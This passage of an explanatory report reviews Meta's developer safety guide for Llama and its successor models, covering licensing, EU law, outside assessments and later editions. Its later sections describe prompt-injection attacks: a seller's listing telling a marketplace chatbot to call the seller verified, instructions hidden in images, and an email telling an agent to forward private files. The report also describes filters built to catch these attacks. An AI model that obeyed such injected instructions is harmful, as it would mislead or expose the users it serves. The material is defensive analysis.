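| Use case | Assess the risks | Certain uses forbidden |
| Filters | Recommended | Not required |
| Safety testing | Recommended | Not required |
| AI presented as human | Advised against | Forbidden |
| Risks and limits | Consider telling users | Known dangers must be disclosed |

The policy's forbidden uses include fraud, malicious code, unlicensed medical or legal practice, and military uses. Developers also agree not to "allow others to use" the model for them. If a swindler used the marketplace's chatbot to write scam messages, Meta could argue that the marketplace had allowed it, but the policy does not specify whether running a chatbot without filters counts as permission. The policy requires developers to disclose only known dangers, so a developer who never tests the product has little to disclose.

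Under the licence, Meta supplies the model "as is" and the user is "solely responsible" for judging whether its use is appropriate. The licence excludes Meta's liability for lost profits and indirect damages. Developers must also indemnify Meta, covering its losses if someone else brings a claim over their use of the model. An "as is" clause is normal for free software, but common open-source licences such as the MIT licence have no such indemnity. Meta can end the licence after a breach and require the developer to delete the model, but it relies largely on others to report breaches.

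Meta also changed how the guide describes the developer's role. In 2023, Meta wrote that developers using open models would "need to ensure" that their products were safe, but in April 2024 it wrote that they "will have more power to ensure" this. The new wording presents a duty as an advantage, while the licence still assigns the risk to the developer.

### Who should be responsible

Meta justified the split by saying that only the model provider can effectively carry out some measures, while others work only inside a particular application. This is true of many tasks. For example, the marketplace cannot remove personal data from Llama 3's pretraining data, but it has to account for its own refund rules because Meta cannot know them.

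One objection is that Meta knows the most about the model but bears the least risk. Meta has the training data, the red-team findings and the internal test results. Developers get a model card without safety figures and must accept responsibility for whatever the model produces. They could run their own tests, but thousands of companies would then repeat work Meta has already done, and most would do it less well.

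A good argument against holding Meta responsible for developers' decisions is that it does not choose the products, profit directly from most of them or see how people use them. Meta might also stop releasing models if it were liable for every use. Neither point justifies withholding test results or disclaiming responsibility for faults in the model itself. Publishing the rates of unsafe answers and false refusals for each category would take little effort and would help developers decide which filters they need.

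Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, shows what a developer with ample resources could do. Meta said it had followed the guide's main steps when building the assistant on Llama 3. It wrote guidelines for particular subjects, including one that the assistant should summarise several views on a debated policy question instead of giving one opinion. People sorted the assistant's answers according to the guidelines, and Meta trained reward models for safety and helpfulness. Experts red-teamed the assistant, and Meta tested it separately in feeds, chats and search.

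Classifiers check both prompts and answers, so the assistant refuses a question about stealing money from a boss. Meta tells users that they are dealing with AI, lets them rate its answers, and puts visible markers on photorealistic images it generates. Meta published no error rates for the finished assistant, so the example shows that a company can follow the guide but not how well the result works. Meta also had an advantage over the marketplace because it had built the underlying model itself.

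### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation explaining the models' capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents include the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the architecture, the licence and information about the training data. They do not expressly include safety test results. Providers of models already on the market when the rule took effect, including Llama 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models.

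Models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from this duty if they have a free and open-source licence and their weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts Llama 3 70B's training at about 6.3 × 10²⁴, below that threshold.

Llama 3's licence may disqualify it from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for permission to use it, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission lists restrictions triggered by the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. On that reading, Meta owes developers the documentation the Act requires, though only the EU's Court of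 Justice can interpret the Act definitively.

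## How the guide was judged and what replaced it

New America's Open Technology Institute reviewed the 2023 edition of the guide, and researchers at Stanford University scored Meta on the edition it issued for Llama 4. Neither assessed the April 2024 text, but most of New America's criticisms still apply to it because Meta kept much of the 2023 wording.

### New America on the 2023 edition

In November 2023, New America called the guide a good discussion of what developers should consider, but "somewhat frustratingly inspecific". It wanted Meta to work through hypothetical products and add technical detail, or at least point readers to the relevant documentation. It warned that even well-intentioned developers might struggle to act responsibly. Meta expected developers to imagine how people could abuse their product, try those abuses themselves and guard against them, which New America thought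 was a lot to ask, but not too much.

New America's most practical suggestion was to narrow the use case, a topic Meta had covered in one paragraph. Its example was a chatbot that compares colleges for prospective students. If the chatbot answers only questions about higher education, its developers probably don't have to worry about it giving out recipes for chlorine gas. They also have less reason to collect personal data. The marketplace could likewise have its chatbot decline anything unrelated to phones, orders or accounts. This would not stop a swindler who wants help wording a phone listing, and New America acknowledged that a chatbot limited to a narrow topic can still be misused.

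The April 2024 edition met few of these requests. Meta made the content policy part of the first stage and linked to a hazard taxonomy, so the advice was somewhat more specific. But the guide still did not follow a product through the four stages or recommend limiting a product to its subject.

New America judged the guide by reading it, without asking developers how they used it. Willison criticized the prompt injection passage the following month, but Meta repeated the passage in every edition through September 2024.

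### What Stanford's index measured

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. A company receives one point for each indicator it satisfies, usually by disclosing specific information.

The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2024) reports that companies in the 2024 index averaged 89% on documentation for downstream deployers but only 31% on model mitigations, the measures meant to reduce a model's risks. Stanford CRFM (2024) added that the effectiveness of companies' guardrails and the ways people use the models remained largely opaque. These averages cover all the companies, so they do not assess any particular edition of Meta's guide.

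In the December 2025 round, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* assessed Llama 4 and gave Meta the point for "documentation for responsible use", commenting that the "Llama developer use guide suffices". A company can also earn this point by stating that it provides no such documentation. The point therefore shows that Meta was open about what it offered, but does not measure whether the advice was clear, correct or useful.

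Stanford CRFM gave Meta another point for recommending protections against attacks, because of Llama Guard. Meta received no points for disclosing how, or how often, it enforces its Acceptable Use Policy. It also received none for user feedback, which required both a way to submit feedback and a summary of what users reported. In the guide, Meta asks developers to track how often users report bad answers, but it did not publish comparable information about its own model.

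### Whether developers followed it

Many developers get Llama from a cloud company instead of downloading it from Meta. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle among the hosts and says they may add their own terms. When Microsoft offered Llama 4 on its Azure cloud, it told customers that Meta had built the models with the best practices in the Developer Use Guide. Microsoft's statement describes Meta's work and is not evidence that Microsoft's customers read the guide or found it helpful.

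Opinions of the models and filters don't show what people thought of the guide. A developer can complain about Llama 2's refusals, or install Llama Guard after seeing its test scores, without opening the guide. Another can follow the guide's advice closely while using a different company's model and filter.

None of these assessments tested whether the guide changed what developers did. Meta cannot learn this by monitoring use, because when someone else runs the model, Meta sees the inputs and outputs only if they are shared or published. Researchers could give the guide to some development teams but not others, then test the finished products with the same attacks and harmless questions. Interviews would be cheaper and could show which advice developers skipped and why, but developers might overstate how much they had followed.

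Without such evidence, the best way to judge the guide is by its content, which Meta revised three times in the year after April 2024.

### The July 2024 edition

Meta first revised the guide with the release of Llama 3.1, three months after the April edition. It added a chapter on capabilities that call for extra care: using tools, working in several languages and writing code.

In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that the surrounding software passes to another program. For example, if a user asks about tomorrow's weather, the model can request a forecast from a weather service and use it in its answer. The marketplace's chatbot could look up orders or search the phone listings this way.

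Meta warns that a tool can send the model a "poisoned request" and that the model can send the tool a malicious query. It recommends using Llama Guard to check any text from the tool before the answer reaches the user. It also asks developers to examine the security of outside services and to tell users when a tool has contributed to an answer.

Meta recommends Prompt Guard, a new classifier that it trained on a large collection of attacks, to detect jailbreaks and instructions injected in text from other sources. Llama Guard, which sorts content by subject, might let through the dishonest seller's instruction to call the seller verified, because the sentence isn't violent, hateful or sexual. Prompt Guard is meant to recognize the sentence as an instruction to the chatbot.

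This filled one of the more serious gaps in the April edition, which had no tool for detecting such instructions. But Meta gives no error rates for Prompt Guard in the guide. Honest sellers also write instructions, such as "message me before paying", so the marketplace would need to check how many ordinary listings the classifier flags.

The faulty definition of prompt injection remains a few pages before the new chapter, and nothing connects it to the description of poisoned tool replies.

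The advice on languages also improved. Meta had fine-tuned the April models only for English, while Llama 3.1 supports eight languages, including Spanish. Meta now writes that developers "must ensure" that the model fully supports any language they use, in performance and safety. It explains that a model may produce text in a language that nobody has properly tested for safety, so fluent answers can be misleading. Developers can add a filter that blocks unsupported languages. For example, if a customer wrote to the marketplace in Polish, the chatbot could pass the message to a person. A misprint reverses Meta's reason for the filter. The text refers to languages that "might now be adequately safety tuned", where Meta must have meant "not".

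The third part of the new chapter moves the coding advice into the main text. Alongside Code Shield, it recommends Llama Guard to catch answers that help with cyberattacks.

Meta also announced that implementations of Llama 3.1 would come with a default safety configuration that developers could customise. In principle, this was the most important change, because the April edition left developers to install every filter themselves. With a default, a developer who does nothing still has some protection. However, the guide does not specify which filters the configuration includes or how strict they are. The default also would not protect someone who loads the bare weights into their own software.

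The pages on filtering barely changed and still do not mention Llama Guard. The section on alignment and helpfulness is the same, so it still gives developers no method for measuring false refusals. Meta restored the word "unsafe", which it had dropped in April from its advice on tuning a pretrained model.

### The September 2024 edition

The next revision accompanied Llama 3.2, which included Meta's first models able to interpret images. Meta told developers they were responsible for adding filters to stop users uploading illegal images. It said they should also restrict images and questions that would reveal someone's identity, health or other private information without a legal right to it. If the marketplace accepted photographs of damaged phones, some might also show a face, a delivery label or messages on the screen.

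Users can also attack the model through images. They can put written instructions in a picture, or split a forbidden request between the picture and the text so that neither looks suspicious alone. Meta correctly calls the hidden instructions "prompt injections". It recommends a version of Llama Guard that can check images and warns that prompts are harder to filter when they include pictures.

The April edition covered models that handled only text, so this advice did more to prepare developers for a new capability than to correct that edition. It was also of limited use in Europe. Meta explains in its answers to developers that the Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy gives companies based in the EU no right to build with the image models.

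The release also included small models, with one billion and three billion parameters, that can run on phones and other devices. Meta cautions that these models do not suit every use and refers readers to the model card for a description of the intended uses. Developers therefore have a little more to consider when choosing a use case than they did in April, when Meta mainly asked them to assess who could be affected.

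Meta seems to have revised this edition in a hurry. The contents page still refers to Llama 3.1, and the misprint about languages remains. More importantly, the new overview leaves out the default safety configuration and the list of safeguards from July. Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and Code Shield still appear, but only in the sections on particular capabilities.

### The Developer Use Guide for Llama 4

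Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and changed the guide's name to Developer Use Guide. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes two downloadable models, Scout and Maverick, which accept text and images and support 12 languages.

According to Meta's *Developer Use Guide* page, the new edition includes an overview of the models, more advice on system-level safety, and guidance on agents and model reasoning. An agent carries out a task in several steps, often using tools and deciding what to do next from the results. Model reasoning means working through intermediate steps before answering.

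The April 2024 edition mostly assumed that the product would generate text for a person to read. An agent's mistake can have consequences before anyone reads its output. If the marketplace let its chatbot issue refunds, a filter on the final answer would act too late to stop a payment to a swindler. The software would have to check each refund before issuing it, perhaps by requiring staff approval.

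Meta's companion page, *Developer use guide resources*, fills some of the practical gaps in the April text, most clearly in the advice on filters. Under "System-level alignment", where a developer would look for a filter, Meta now lists Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard and Code Shield. The page also links to ready-made code and to instructions for tuning Llama Guard on the developer's own data.

The page also has more detailed advice for companies that hire annotators. The April 2024 edition did not explain what good annotator instructions should contain. Meta now recommends giving plenty of examples for the particular task, listing the policy categories to label, and deciding which languages to cover. It also suggests considering two or three reviews of each item to improve quality. For the marketplace, a second reviewer might notice that the first had labelled an angry but legitimate refund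 request as abuse.

The page also links to Meta's research papers, fine-tuning code and public testing tools, which partly meets New America's request for technical references. It does not mention false refusals, although Meta had worked on them in its own models. Meta wrote in the Llama 4 model card, quoted by Stanford CRFM, that it put great emphasis on reducing refusals of harmless prompts and included borderline prompts in its safety data. Meta could easily have added a short set of such prompts to the page.

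The companion page is also slightly out of date. It recommends Llama Guard 3, although Meta's *Get started with Llama* presents Llama Guard 4 as the version that supports Llama 4. This may do no harm in a product that handles only text, since Wu and colleagues found that the older version scored higher on their prompts. But a developer whose product accepts images needs a safeguard that can check them.

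### Muse and the guide's status in 2026

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to *Meta Muse Spark Developer Guide 2026* (Kim, 2026). Unlike Llama, it was proprietary. Developers could not download or alter it, according to AI Directory's *Meta releases Muse Spark AI model for its social apps*, and Meta at first planned only a private preview for selected partners. By September, Meta was offering developers a later version in a public preview.

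Customers need less guidance when Meta runs the model and can step in itself. They still have to decide what their product should refuse and test whether it does.

Meta moved only partly to proprietary models. In August 2026, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on a personal computer (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). On 15 October, it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the downloadable form of an existing Muse model. Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

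Developers can fine-tune Muse Spark Open, as they could Llama 3, and Meta encourages them to do so. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because its weights are open. It also reports that the model met the release thresholds in its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks. Meta refers readers to the model card and promises a full evaluation report, but the announcement does not mention the Developer Use Guide.

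Meta's newer safety documents serve a different purpose from the guide. Meta says its Safety & Preparedness Reports cover its risk assessments, test results, reasons for deployment and remaining limitations. The April 2024 model card lacked such results, but evaluating a model cannot replace advice on writing a content policy or testing a finished product.

Meta had not withdrawn the guide. In August 2026, it still told developers who use Llama to follow the "applicable Developer Use Guide" and listed the guide under its old name on its open-source page. A copy of the developer site from 22 September shows the guide under "Safety", next to Llama Protections, although by then Meta featured the Muse models most prominently.

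The Llama 4 edition appears to be the latest. In November 2026, Meta's *News for Developers* featured Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder, but none of the posts displayed announced a new edition of the guide. Much of the advice would suit the Muse models, since any product can have a content policy, a red team and a feedback button, but Meta describes the current guide only in terms of Llama models, and the "Responsible Use" page is part of the Llama documentation.

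The lack of a guide for Muse matters especially for Muse Glimmer. Meta suggests using it for an agent that manages a person's schedule, drafts replies and organises files, which requires extensive access to private information. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to forward some of those files. Meta released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Developers of such an agent would have to use the advice on tools and agents that Meta wrote for Llama.
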